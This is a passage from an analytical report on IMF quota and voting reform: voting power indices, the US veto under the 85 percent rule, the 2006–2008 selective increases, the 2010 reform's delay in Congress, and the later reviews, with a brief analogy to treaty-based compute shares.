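| United States | 23.26 | 2.91 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 5.54 | 2.91 | 6.14 |
| China | 5.49 | 2.91 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 4.84 | 2.91 | 5.31 |
| India | 2.43 | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Brazil | 2.05 | 2.59 | 2.22 |

When a simple majority is enough, the United States has more power than its share of the votes, because it can give many different coalitions a majority. When 85 percent is required, the index gives it the same power as Germany. Very few coalitions reach 85 percent, and most of those that do have so few votes to spare that losing Germany would defeat them, as losing the United States would.

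The tie with Germany reflects how much harder the 85 percent rule makes it for a country to pass a revision, though it looks absurd because only the United States has a veto. To pass its own proposal by simple majority, the United States needs allies with 33.5 percent of the total votes, or about two-fifths of the votes held by other members. At 85 percent, it needs allies with 68.5 percent, or more than four-fifths.

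Leech's *Voting Power In The Governance Of The International Monetary Fund* concluded that the 85 percent rule is counterproductive for the United States if it wants an active role in the IMF. He recommended simple majorities for all decisions, with new voting weights that would give each country the power members intended it to have. In his 1998 paper, he saw his results as confirming a warning by John Maynard Keynes, Britain's chief negotiator at Bretton Woods, that American insistence on a veto might backfire.

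Petróczy suggests a smaller change, to a threshold of 58 or 60 percent, where each member's power would most closely match its share of the votes. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power and 16.49 percent of the votes. About 26 percent of all possible coalitions could pass a proposal at that threshold, compared with roughly half under a simple majority. Either economist's plan would need the agreement of the United States, which would lose its veto.

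These indices treat every coalition as equally likely. Real quota votes follow long negotiations and often pass with more than 90 percent of the vote. Long before the governors vote, the directors drop proposals that the United States would block, and the indices don't measure this influence because they count only hypothetical coalitions. They are more useful for working out what a voting rule makes possible than for identifying who shaped a particular deal.

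Voting power indices can also show whether a reform changed anything beyond the vote shares. Leech and Leech (2012), in *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, compared the distribution of power in 2006 and 2012 and called the effects of the reforms "disappointingly small". An earlier working paper by Leech found that if the European Union voted as a single bloc, it would have its own veto over decisions requiring an 85 percent majority. The United States would keep its veto but lose power over ordinary decisions.

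### The case for the veto and the case against it

The main argument for the veto is that the IMF needs American money, and the United States will provide it only if it has some control over how the organisation changes. Work by the political economists Blomberg and Broz (2013) supports part of this argument. They treat the IMF as a kind of insurance scheme in which rich countries finance help for poorer ones. In their model, rich countries are willing to contribute more when their votes depend on their contributions, because they gain more control over how the IMF uses the money.

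Ranck and Smith, writing for the Bretton Woods Committee, recommend the Sixteenth Review's increase to an American audience partly because it preserves the country's veto and leading role. A revision that ended the veto would be much harder to get through Congress. Some American policymakers also resist losing influence because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a larger voting share could help China advance policies contrary to American interests.

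Blomberg and Broz's theory supports weighted voting better than it supports a veto. If votes depend on contributions, a member that contributes slightly less should lose only a little influence. Under the 85 percent rule, however, the United States could reduce its quota share from 17.4 to 16 percent and keep its veto, but lose it with a further cut of 0.2 percentage points. Japan also contributes a great deal and has no veto, yet it has remained a member.

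Critics' main objection is that the veto preserves an outdated distribution of power. A statement published by Common Dreams (2009), a progressive American news site, said the IMF's structure reflected the world of 1944 much more than the present one. It pointed out that the United States, with 16.7 percent of the votes, could block important decisions and potential reforms. *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007), from the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, argued that the IMF was losing legitimacy because developing countries had too little control over its decisions.

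These critics want different remedies. Leech would keep weighted voting but remove the special majorities. The political scientists David Rapkin and Jonathan Strand, whose work Petróczy reviews, favour a double majority, which requires a majority of both the weighted votes and the member countries. This would end the American veto if it required only a simple majority of the weighted votes. If members kept the 85 percent requirement and also required a majority of countries, they would only make revision harder.

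The strongest argument for the veto is that a member might leave the IMF if it lost it. The Articles let any member withdraw at any time by written notice, which takes effect on the day the IMF receives it. The IMF must then settle accounts with the member and return its subscription, minus what it owes. Members can restrict this right only by unanimous agreement. It is hard to judge whether the United States would leave over the loss of its veto, because it has been able to block every general review since the IMF began.

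## What did the selective increases of 2006 and 2008 change?

In 2001 the IMF gave an ad hoc quota increase to China alone. That brought China's quota to SDR 6,369.2 million, but five years later China had only 2.98 percent of all quotas, the same share as Canada. In September 2006, at their annual meeting in Singapore, the IMF's governors approved ad hoc increases for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey, and promised a second round for more countries within two years. They approved that round in April 2008, with increases for 54 members, but it did not take effect until March 2011.

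### Four countries in Singapore

The four increases of 2006 added SDR 3.81 billion to the IMF's quotas, or 1.8 percent of the total. The quotas in the table below come from a press release on the proposal (IMF 2006), and the shares come from the IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008).

| Member | Quota before (SDR million) | Quota after (SDR million) | Increase (%) | Share before (%) | Share after (%) |
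|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,369.2 | 8,090.1 | 27 | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Korea | 1,633.6 | 2,927.3 | 79 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Mexico | 2,585.8 | 3,152.8 | 22 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Turkey | 964.0 | 1,191.3 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

*Quotas and Voice* (2006), by IMF staff, explains how the countries were chosen. A country's actual quota share had to be well below its calculated share under the formulas then in use, and all four chosen countries had calculated shares at least 50 percent above their actual ones. Its shares of world GDP, openness, variability and reserves also each had to be larger than its quota share. Members hadn't yet agreed on a new formula, but they expected it to use these four variables, and a country underrepresented on all four would be underrepresented whatever weights members chose.

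No other country passed both tests. Spain failed because of its reserves, according to *IMF Quota Reform*, an Elcano Royal Institute analysis by the Bank of Spain economist Santiago Fernández de Lis. China only just passed, with a share of world variability 1.6 percent larger than its quota share.

The staff paper gave options for a combined increase of 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 percent of total quotas. The Executive Board decided to close a third of the gap between each country's actual and calculated share, which required a combined increase of 1.8 percent. The Board explained in its report to the governors, *Quota and Voice Reform in the International Monetary Fund* (2006), that it had kept the increases modest partly to "preserve incentives" for deeper reform. Presumably some directors feared that China and Korea would lose interest in a new formula once they had most of what they wanted.

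### Why India and Brazil voted no

Each of the other 180 members lost a little under 2 percent of its quota share. India's share fell from 1.95 to 1.91 percent and Brazil's from 1.42 to 1.40 percent, although the reform was meant to give developing countries more say. India's finance minister, P. Chidambaram, complained in Singapore that some developing countries had to give up part of their quotas to others. He wanted the overrepresented countries to give up quota instead, and the new formula, new quotas and extra basic votes to come in a single package. *IMF adopts quota proposal amidst disquiet by many* (Khor, 2006) quotes him as calling the formula behind the first stage "hopelessly flawed".

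He had a point. At the time, the IMF ran five formulas and took whichever was higher, the result of the original Bretton Woods formula or the average of the two lowest results from the other four. As Fernández de Lis noted, this gave Austria a larger calculated quota than Brazil. The IMF later published results for the old and new formulas side by side, with slightly more recent data than the members had in Singapore:

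| Member | Actual quota share before 2006 (%) | Calculated share, old formulas (%) | Calculated share, 2008 formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.95 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Brazil | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| Argentina | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Egypt | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

India and Brazil were overrepresented under the old formulas, so they had no chance of a first-round increase. The 2008 formula made both underrepresented. GlobalCapital's *New front emerges on IMF reform vote* reported that Argentina and Egypt had joined them in a statement calling the first-round proposal "clearly unacceptable". But Argentina and Egypt remained overrepresented under the new formula, so they had reason to dislike almost any realignment.

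Other opponents doubted that the second stage would ever come. In the *Communiqué of the Seventy-Sixth Meeting of the Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four* (2006), ministers of the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on IMF matters, welcomed the four increases but objected that the package did too little for developing countries as a group.

The resolution passed with 90.6 percent of the votes. Fernández de Lis counted 156 countries in favour and 23, including most of Latin America, against. The IMF did not publish how each country voted. India, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt together had about 4.7 percent of the votes, far short of the roughly 15 percent needed to block the change.

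### Why a small increase could pass

The opponents failed largely because most of the countries whose shares fell lost very little. Malaysia's quota share, for example, fell from 0.70 to 0.68 percent. A country with 0.1 percent of quotas would have lost less than two thousandths of a percentage point, hardly enough to justify a dispute with China. The United States lost the most, about 0.3 percentage points, but kept its veto.

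The first stage was also easy to carry out. Only the four countries whose quotas rose had to consent and pay, within 30 days of the resolution unless the Executive Board gave them longer. The increases did not need approval from the US Congress, because the US quota did not change, and they required no amendment of the Articles.

The four increases might have failed without the promise of a second stage. The governors asked the Executive Board to agree on a new quota formula by spring 2008, and to recommend further increases and at least a doubling of basic votes by the annual meetings that autumn. GlobalCapital's *Fund pressured to tilt reform to the poor* reported that the Board added several of its commitments only after three directors representing African countries threatened to oppose the whole package.

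That threat was serious. African members had 6.0 percent of the votes before the reform, according to the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010). If all of them voted yes in the end, the resolution would have received just under 85 percent of the votes without them.

African governments had good reason to worry about realignment. Fernández de Lis estimated that fully applying the old formulas would have halved the lower-income members' combined share of votes, from 16 to 8 percent. The resolution therefore barred any second-round quota increase from taking effect until the amendment on basic votes was in force, so that the poorest members would not have to wait for their additional votes while others gained theirs.

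Several governments voted yes because of a promised second stage of reform. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that a step in the right direction was better than no movement (Dawn, *Pakistan backs IMF's reform proposals*). Malaysia's minister called the second stage the real test and asked advanced economies to limit their claims. One IMF director called the four increases a "pre-payment" (GlobalCapital, *Quota struggle over soul of Fund*).

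The promise was not binding. The governors had asked the Board for proposals by a certain date, but any proposal would again need 85 percent of the votes, and nothing obliged the United States or anyone else to support it. India and the other opponents had to rely on the embarrassment of breaking a public promise.

### Fifty-four increases and more basic votes

The Board delivered its proposals on 28 March 2008, and the governors approved them a month later by what the IMF called a large margin. They voted on the quotas and the amendment in a single resolution, so no member could accept one and reject the other.

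The second round raised quotas by a further 9.55 percent, which brought the total for both rounds to 11.5 percent. Any member underrepresented under the new formula could have an increase, and the basic rule was to close the same proportion of each country's gap, measured from its share before 2006. These were the main gains and losses from the two rounds together, in percent of all quotas:

| Member | Before 2006 | After first round | After second round | Total change (percentage points) |
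|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.98 | 3.72 | 4.00 | +1.02 |
| Korea | 0.76 | 1.35 | 1.41 | +0.65 |
| India | 1.95 | 1.91 | 2.44 | +0.50 |
| Brazil | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.78 | +0.36 |
| Japan | 6.23 | 6.12 | 6.56 | +0.33 |
| Mexico | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.52 | +0.31 |
| United States | 17.38 | 17.08 | 17.67 | +0.29 |
| Canada | 2.98 | 2.93 | 2.67 | −0.31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.27 | 3.21 | 2.93 | −0.34 |
| France | 5.02 | 4.94 | 4.51 | −0.52 |
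| United Kingdom | 5.02 | 4.94 | 4.51 | −0.52 |

In all, 4.9 percentage points of quota share moved to the 54 members that received increases. Korea's quota more than doubled over the two rounds, and Singapore's rose by 63 percent. For members that received no increase, quotas in SDRs stayed the same, but their share of total quotas fell by about a tenth.

The basic rule would have given India almost no increase, because its calculated share was only 0.05 percentage points above its actual share. The Board added a special rule for emerging and developing economies whose share of world GDP at purchasing power parity was more than 75 percent above their quota share. These countries received at least 40 percent more quota than they had before 2006. India and Brazil, the two largest opponents of the Singapore plan, each got exactly 40 percent in its second stage, and both ended up above their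 calculated shares.

Korea and Mexico benefited from another exception, which guaranteed each of the first four countries a quota increase of at least 15 percent in the second round. The Board described all these exceptions to the basic rule as one-time elements of the reform.

### What the advanced economies gave up

Six advanced economies made part of the room for these extras by taking less than the formula offered. The IMF's managing director had planned in 2006 to ask large advanced countries to do this. The United States took only the increase it needed to keep the voting share it had after Singapore. Germany, Italy and Japan accepted the same proportional reduction of their gaps as the United States. Ireland and Luxembourg, which were far below their calculated shares, limited their increases to 50 percent.

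Based on the published shares, ordinary cases such as Spain and Greece closed about 30 percent of their gaps, while the United States, Japan and Germany closed only about 18 percent. At the ordinary rate, the United States would have had almost 17.9 percent of quotas instead of 17.67, so it gave up roughly a fifth of a percentage point.

But the United States gave up only share it didn't need to keep the margin it wanted above the veto threshold. Its increase was still nearly a quarter of the whole second round, and more than three times China's. If it had taken nothing and other countries' increases had been unchanged, its voting share would have dropped to about 15.07 percent once the reform was complete. It would still have had a veto, but would have lost it with the next small selective increase for other countries.

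### Tripled basic votes

When the IMF began, each member had 250 basic votes regardless of its quota, and these made up 11.3 percent of all votes. Each member still had 250 in 2005, but quotas had grown, so basic votes were only 2.1 percent of the total. The 2008 amendment tripled them to about 750 per member and fixed their share of the total from then on. In 2006, IMF staff had cited the Asian Development Bank as an example of such a rule, because basic votes there have always made up 20 percent of the total.

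The governors had asked for at least a doubling of basic votes, which every member holds in equal number. In the August 2006 paper, staff calculated that a doubling would protect low-income members' voting share against ad hoc increases of a little more than 8.5 percent of quotas. The 2006 and 2008 increases totaled 11.5 percent, so low-income members would probably have lost voting share if basic votes had been doubled instead of tripled.

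Because of basic votes, 135 members gained voting share, many more than gained quota share. Ethiopia's quota share fell from 0.063 to 0.056 percent, but its voting share rose from 0.073 to 0.083 percent. Emerging and developing countries as a group gained 2.7 percentage points of voting share but only 1.1 points of quota share. The extra votes did not bring larger loans or SDR allocations.

Common Dreams' *IMF Voting Shares* (2009) called the change in votes very slight after twelve years of effort by reformers, and pointed out that the high-income countries still had a solid majority. The IMF's table shows the advanced economies' share of votes falling from 60.6 to 57.9 percent, still a majority. In 2006, the Bretton Woods Project had estimated that this share would fall to about 59 percent, assuming that basic votes would only double.

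### The wait until 2011

The link between quotas and basic votes, which had reassured African members in 2006, now delayed the quota increases for all members. Members had until 31 October 2008 to consent to their increases, but these could not take effect until the amendment on basic votes did. By early March 2010, 65 members with about 70 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010). By early June the IMF counted 78 members with 74.4 percent, still short of the required 85 percent.

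The amendment entered into force on 3 March 2011, as Capital FM's *Long sought IMF voting reform takes effect* (2011) reported. Congress had authorised the American quota increase in 2009, so the United States probably wasn't the main cause of the delay after that. Many governments took a long time to get a change of little domestic interest through their legislatures.

The delay most affected countries that had waited for the second round. China received most of its gain soon after the Singapore meeting, but India, which had wanted everything adopted together, got its first increase more than four years later.

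### Momentum or relief?

The increases of 2006 and 2008 might have made the larger reform of 2010 easier by getting members used to realignment and setting a timetable for more. Or they might have made a general realignment less likely by satisfying the countries with the strongest claims to larger quotas. The directors evidently took the second possibility seriously in 2006, since they kept the first increases small to preserve the incentive for a general realignment.

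There is decent evidence that each round of increases built momentum for the next. The promise made in Singapore led to a new formula and a second round on time. The 2008 resolution then called for further realignment, beginning with the Fourteenth Review, and IMF staff wrote in 2010 that members had seen the 2008 reform as a first step. The new formula also saved time, because many directors thought in September 2009 that they couldn't usefully improve it before the review's deadline and so used it as it was. The 2010 package moved another 6.2 percentage points of quota share to underrepresented countries.

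The case for relief looks stronger at the start of 2008 than it does later. A general increase was unlikely in the Thirteenth Review, because the directors saw no need for more money. The review ended that January without one while members were negotiating the selective package, so the timing is weak evidence that the package had replaced a general realignment. Selective increases were probably the only realignment on offer.

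The two rounds did not relieve the pressure for more, and the IMFC called for the further 5 percent shift only a year and a half after April 2008. IMF staff calculated that underrepresented members would still be 9.9 percentage points short in total after all the 2008 increases. A provisional update with one more year of data raised that shortfall to 10.8 points. Selective increases on this scale could not satisfy the fast-growing economies for long, because their calculated shares kept rising.

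The financial crisis makes it hard to know how much the earlier steps mattered. Ministers brought the Fourteenth Review forward as part of their response to the crisis, and the IMF had to reconsider how much money it needed. The 2008 resolution might have led to a slower and smaller revision without the crisis, but the crisis might also have led members to a large revision without the 2006 agreement in Singapore. The earlier rounds probably helped most by settling the method, since the directors started in 2010 with an agreed formula and recent examples of advanced countries accepting less than they were due under it.

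## Why did the 2010 reform take five years to come into force?

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas and to move more than 6 percentage points of quota share to underrepresented members. No quota changed until early 2016. The Obama administration had led the push for the reform and voted for it, but the US Congress took five years to approve it, and under the terms of the agreement every other member had to wait too.

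### What members agreed

The reform would double total quotas, from about SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion. Countries that lent to the IMF through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) would reduce their credit lines in return, so much of the new quota money would replace credit they had already promised. In their resolution, *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas and Reform of the Executive Board* (2010), the IMF's governors also asked for the next review to finish by January 2014, almost two years early.

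The Congressional Research Service compared quota shares after the 2008 reform with those that members agreed in 2010:

| Member | Before (%) | Agreed in 2010 (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | +2.39 |
| Brazil | 1.79 | 2.32 | +0.53 |
| Korea | 1.41 | 1.80 | +0.39 |
| Mexico | 1.52 | 1.87 | +0.35 |
| India | 2.44 | 2.75 | +0.31 |
| Spain | 1.69 | 2.00 | +0.31 |
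| Russia | 2.50 | 2.71 | +0.21 |
| Japan | 6.56 | 6.46 | −0.10 |
| France | 4.51 | 4.23 | −0.28 |
| United Kingdom | 4.51 | 4.23 | −0.28 |
| United States | 17.69 | 17.40 | −0.29 |
| Netherlands | 2.17 | 1.83 | −0.34 |
| Canada | 2.67 | 2.31 | −0.36 |
| Germany | 6.12 | 5.58 | −0.54 |
| Belgium | 1.93 | 1.34 | −0.59 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | −0.83 |

China moved from sixth place to third. Saudi Arabia gave up the most share, and Belgium lost almost a third of what it had.

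The rest of the bargain concerned the Executive Board. Until then, the five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director, and the other members elected theirs, mostly in groups. The reform would make all 24 seats elective, which required an amendment of the Articles of Agreement. The advanced European countries, which held eight or nine of the seats, promised to give up two of them to emerging and developing countries. That promise had less legal force than the rest of the bargain because the governors only took note of it.

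### Why the losers accepted

Doubling total quotas made a loss of share easier to accept, because every member's quota still rose in SDRs. Even Belgium's went up by about 40 percent. A larger quota also probably meant a larger loan if the country ever needed to borrow.

The 2008 financial crisis gave the rich countries a reason to want a bigger IMF. According to *Why is the IMF at an impasse* (Wade and Vestergaard, 2015), the US administration led the effort to persuade reluctant European governments, and the G20 countries reached agreement at their Seoul summit in November 2010. By then the IMF was lending to Greece, and European governments needed it to have enough money to help them through the euro-area crisis, so they were poorly placed to insist on keeping all their seats.

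Britain and France had equal quotas, but with China in third place, one of them would become the sixth-largest member and lose its right to appoint a director. Neither would let the other get ahead. Abolishing appointed seats would remove this problem, and both countries accepted new quotas of SDR 20,155.1 million each.

The United States gave up little. Its total financial commitment would stay the same, because it would move money from the NAB to its quota, and it would still have enough votes to block major decisions. The Congressional Research Service quotes a former American representative at the IMF as saying the aim was to "gain political good will" by taking the lead in correcting an unfair structure.

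### The tie to the board amendment

No quota increase could take effect until members had met three conditions. Members with 70 percent of quotas had to consent to their increases. The amendment on basic votes from the 2008 reform had to enter into force, which it did in March 2011. The new amendment on the Executive Board also had to enter into force. This required 85 percent of the votes, and the other members could not reach that without the United States because they had only about 83.25 percent.

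Wade and Vestergaard, who interviewed IMF staff and directors in February 2015, report that the United States insisted on this tie. Without it, the quota increases could have started before Congress agreed to the American one. If every other member had then paid for its increase, the US quota share would have fallen from 17.7 to about 9.7 percent and its voting share to a little over 9 percent. The United States would have lost its veto and could have regained it only by getting its own increase through Congress. The tie protected the veto if Congress refused, but it also meant that a refusal would block the increases for every member.

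The tie also gave the United States leverage over Europe. If European governments were slow to give up their two seats, Washington could hold back the quota increase just when they most needed a well-funded IMF. This partly worked. Belgium and the Netherlands merged their groups in November 2012, and by Wade and Vestergaard's count the advanced European countries had given up one and two-thirds seats by early 2015. (The fraction comes from countries taking turns in a seat.) Members in Asia, Africa and Latin America had expected a different outcome, but most of the gain went to eastern European countries such as Poland and Hungary, which the IMF classed as emerging markets. Turkey also got a turn.

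### From the 2012 target to January 2016

The governors approved the package on 15 December 2010 with 95.32 percent of the votes. Each member committed to use its "best efforts" to complete the necessary steps by the annual meetings of October 2012.

Four months before that deadline, the IMF (2012) warned that little time was left. Members with 66.84 percent of quotas had consented to their increases, but 70 percent was required. The amendment was much further from the acceptances it needed, and 75 members had not sent a valid reply on either the increases or the amendment. The table below shows the amendment's progress toward acceptance at four dates, and what that progress would have been if the United States had also accepted it.

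| Date | Members accepting | Their votes (%) | With the United States added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 80 | 55.1 | 71.8 |
| January 2014 | 141 | 76.1 | 92.9 |
| March 2015 | 146 | 77.1 | 93.8 |
| August 2015 | 147 | 77.3 | 94.0 |

In June 2012, approval from Congress would not have been enough to bring the amendment into force, because many other governments were also late, including some that stood to gain. Russia, for example, had consented to its larger quota but hadn't accepted the amendment on which that quota depended. The reform would probably have missed its target date even if Congress had acted promptly. By January 2014 at the latest, only the United States was holding up the reform. By March 2015, members with 80.17 percent of quotas had consented to the quota increases, which could have taken effect without American consent if they had not been tied to the amendment.

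The Obama administration first included the reform in a formal budget request in 2013, after the target date had passed. In March 2014 senators removed the IMF provisions from a Ukraine aid bill. That October the IMF's members agreed to consider alternatives if the reform was not complete by the end of the year. On 12 December Christine Lagarde, the IMF's managing director, announced that the American budget bill also left out the reform (IMF 2014).

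In February 2015 the governors asked the Executive Board for interim steps by 30 June. In June the Board reported that it needed more time (IMF 2015). It planned to choose an interim solution in September if the United States still hadn't ratified the reform, and to finish the work by mid-December. It also kept extending the deadline for members to consent to their new quotas, by then six months at a time.

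On 18 December 2015 the House of Representatives voted 316 to 113 for a federal funding bill that included the IMF provisions. The Senate passed it by 65 to 33 (Bretton Woods Committee, 2015). The board amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, five years and six weeks after the governors' vote, and members could then pay for their new quotas.

### Why Congress held back

The administration needed authorisation from Congress for the larger US quota and the board amendment. Republicans controlled the House from January 2011, and many of them disliked the IMF, the Obama administration, or both. The reform preserved the US veto, so they had to object on other grounds.

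One reason was the cost. About $56.7 billion would move from the American credit line under the NAB to the American quota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015). The total commitment would not change, but the transfer might still require Congress to appropriate money because the accounting rules had changed. From 1980 the federal budget had treated a contribution as an exchange of assets and recorded no spending, because the Treasury received a claim on the IMF equal in value to the dollars it gave. In 2009 Congress began to treat new contributions more like loans that might not be repaid, with an extra charge for market risk. On that basis, the budget recorded a cost of $5 billion for about $108 billion of new commitments.

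The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the 2010 reform at $315 million, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF credibility risks being caught between East and West*. This was less than 1 percent of the amount to be transferred, and small relative to the federal budget. But opponents could now accuse a member of Congress who voted for the reform of spending taxpayers' money on the IMF, an accusation that would have been harder to make under the old accounting.

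Opponents also had a more substantive point, which was that moving $56.7 billion from the NAB to the US quota gave the United States less say over how the IMF used the money, even though total US exposure stayed the same. The IMF can draw on the NAB only after participants with 85 percent of the credit lines agree to activate it, so the United States can block activation. The Executive Board can lend quota money by simple majority.

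The large loans to Europe made this worse. Critics asked why American taxpayers should help rescue euro-area countries when Europe could afford to rescue them itself. Republican members introduced bills in 2011 and 2012 to take back the commitments Congress had approved in 2009. They objected especially to the "systemic exemption", a rule the IMF had adopted in 2010 to lend to Greece. Before that, a country could receive an exceptionally large loan only if it seemed likely to be able to repay its debts. The exemption let the IMF lend despite serious doubts about a country's ability to repay, if refusing might spread the crisis to other countries.

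Some opponents doubted that giving emerging economies more voting power served American interests, since these countries might favour more state-led economic policies. Others thought the IMF did not need larger quotas because it could borrow from its members in a crisis. This second argument became easier to make as the delay went on, because the IMF managed with borrowed money.

Ordinary bargaining also delayed the reform. Almost no American voters cared about IMF quotas, so members of Congress lost nothing by withholding support and could ask for something in return. Wade and Vestergaard write that the administration sometimes promised to fund projects that prominent members wanted. The Treasury had to weigh these deals against the embarrassment of being lectured by China and Brazil at international meetings.

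The administration deserves some of the blame. It waited more than two years to make a formal request, and Wade and Vestergaard complain that successive Treasury secretaries did not speak about the issue in public and that the president did not recruit respected figures from both parties to argue for the reform. It is hard to say how much a stronger campaign would have achieved in a Congress that opposed the president on much larger matters. Still, the reform seems to have stalled mostly because no one in Washington would give up much to pass it. Congress's final terms support this reading, since none of them affected the quotas.

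### What Congress obtained

The most important condition barred the Treasury from transferring the money until it certified that it had taken all necessary steps to have the IMF abolish the systemic exemption. The IMF announced new rules for exceptionally large loans on 29 January 2016, three days after the board amendment entered into force, and the US Treasury (2016) reported to Congress that the exemption was gone.

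Congress also required the administration to get fresh approval for American participation in the NAB after December 2022. The American director at the IMF had to consult Congress before approving very large loans, and the Treasury had to supply an analysis of whether the borrower could carry its debt. The remaining conditions mostly required reports, including one by the Congressional Budget Office on how to account for future contributions.

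The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) judged these conditions manageable and much less harmful than the five years of delay. That seems right, because IMF staff had come to support abolishing the exemption and many other members agreed. If so, a similar deal might have been available a year or two earlier if the administration had offered it.

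Even so, the US Congress had changed the IMF's lending policy by holding up a quota reform. Other members had no vote on the American law, and any that wanted to keep the exemption had to weigh it against the whole quota increase. Many of them could accept the demand this time.

### The attempts to go around Congress

By early 2015 many people who followed the IMF had stopped waiting for Congress to approve the reform. Truman (2015), in *What Next for the IMF?*, counted four failed attempts to win that approval and urged members to prepare for an IMF that might have to raise money and reform itself without the United States. IMF staff wrote a secret paper on the options, which existed only in a few numbered copies.

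The first option, which Torres and the IMF director Paulo Nogueira Batista proposed in *How to reform the IMF now*, was for the governors to split the package with a new resolution. The quota increases would go ahead for every country that had consented, while the board amendment waited for approval by Congress. The resolution needed 85 percent of the votes, so it could not pass without the American governor's vote, but the administration could cast that vote without Congress's approval.

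The obvious difficulty was that the United States would lose its veto as soon as the other members paid for their quota increases. Torres and Batista suggested that the governors promise not to consider any decision requiring 85 percent of the votes without American agreement until the United States had taken up its own increase. They thought this might even lead Congress to act sooner, since it could restore the formal veto at any time by approving the increase.

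Directors and staff who spoke to Wade and Vestergaard thought the United States would never accept this. The promise would have been a gentlemen's agreement that a simple majority could set aside. The United States would have had only about 9 percent of the votes, so the other members could then have amended the Articles over its objection. The claim that Congress alone could restore the veto also had a weak point. The United States could take up its increase only while the period for consent remained open, and the Executive Board extended that period by simple majority. If the other members had let it lapse, the United States would have needed a new resolution passed with 85 percent of the votes. The governors could have dealt with this by fixing a long period in advance, but an administration already accused of weakness abroad would still have had to explain why it had traded a legal right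 for a promise.

The administration never said publicly what it thought of the idea. It was still negotiating with Congress and apparently did not want to suggest that there was another way.

The second idea was an ad hoc increase for a few underrepresented countries, as in 2006. Wade and Vestergaard mention perhaps 20 percent of total quotas, which they say would keep the United States above the veto threshold. That would work only if the United States received part of the increase, which would again require Congress. Without any increase for the United States, a 20 percent rise would have cut its quota share to 14.7 percent. The largest rise that would have preserved its veto was closer to 12 percent.

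However, a much smaller increase would have been enough to change the shares that mattered most. Raising total quotas by about 5 percent, all of it for China, India, Russia, Brazil, Korea and Mexico, would have given those six countries the shares they were promised in 2010. The United States would have kept its veto, with about 15.9 percent of the votes. The administration could have voted for this increase without going to Congress, because the American quota would not have changed.

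Members didn't adopt this ad hoc increase because it would have raised very little money, whereas the 2010 reform was partly meant to double the IMF's own resources. It would also have spread the losses differently. Under the Fourteenth Review, the countries that the quota formula showed as overrepresented gave up the most. Under the ad hoc increase, every other member would have lost the same proportion of its share, just under 5 percent. Belgium would have fallen only to 1.84 percent of quotas instead of 1.34 percent, while the United States would have lost almost 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.3. The larger US loss would have been a penalty of sorts for its delay, but the increase could not pass without the US vote.

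Many directors also feared, reasonably, that a partial solution would let Congress conclude that the full reform was no longer urgent. Any threat to go ahead without Congress was not very credible, because doing so would have been worse for most of them than waiting. *It's Not Over until It's Over* (2015) records that Agustín Carstens, who chaired the IMFC, called all the interim options "suboptimal".

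At its October 2015 meeting in Lima, the IMFC asked the Executive Board for an interim solution that would bring shares as close as possible to the levels agreed in 2010 (IMF's *Communiqué of the Thirty-Second Meeting of the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2015)). Congress approved the reform before the Board adopted one. The threat of being bypassed may have helped persuade Congress, and so may the new lending institutions that China and others had founded since 2010, but there is little direct evidence that either changed many votes.

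### What the American signature was worth

The American vote of December 2010 committed the United States only to best efforts. It arguably didn't deliver even those, since the administration made no formal budget request until after the target date. Other members had no remedy. Because of the tie, the United States kept its veto and its slightly larger share for as long as it failed to act, while China, Brazil and others went without the increases they had negotiated. The United States mostly lost goodwill, and the administration, not Congress, took the criticism at the G20.

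But the 2010 agreement did fix the terms, and members did not reopen the distribution during the five years. The American quota that Congress approved in 2015 was the same SDR 82,994.2 million that the governors had listed in 2010. This mattered a good deal to the countries waiting for larger shares, because a new negotiation could have gone worse for them or failed.

The reform's fixed terms also went out of date. According to the Lowy Institute, Truman calculated in January 2015 that even after the full 2010 reform, another 5 percentage points would still have to move to emerging economies, about four-fifths of it to China. The Executive Board had meanwhile put off work on the next review to avoid distracting from the last one, so underrepresented members had to wait longer both for the increases agreed in 2010 and for any from the next review.

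Congress acted faster on the 2008 quota reform. It approved the American part in 2009, within about a year of the governors' vote, when the financial crisis was recent and the president's party controlled both houses. Two years later, the law still required congressional approval, but Congress was much less likely to approve what the government had agreed to. The same could happen with compute shares. A government could agree in good faith to a smaller share and then lose control of its legislature at the next election. If the treaty kept existing shares in force until every country whose ratification was required had ratified the new ones, that government could keep using its old share for years.

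## Why did the Fifteenth and Sixteenth Reviews leave shares unchanged?

The Fifteenth Review ended in February 2020 with no increase in quotas. The United States opposed an increase, and members funded the IMF by other means. In the Sixteenth, members agreed on how much to increase quotas but not on whose share should grow. That review ended in December 2023 with an equiproportional increase of 50 percent, which leaves every share unchanged. The increase has not yet taken effect because it needs American consent, which requires approval by Congress.

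### Credit lines instead of quotas

Members kept moving the deadline for the Fifteenth Review. The first deadline, January 2014, passed while the US Congress was still holding up the 2010 reform. After that reform took effect in 2016, members moved the deadline to the 2017 annual meetings, and then to the 2019 annual meetings.

IMF staff saw a need for larger quotas, but the US Treasury told Congress in late 2018 that it opposed a change because the IMF already had ample resources. No quota change could pass without the American vote, so the other members had to look for money outside the quotas.

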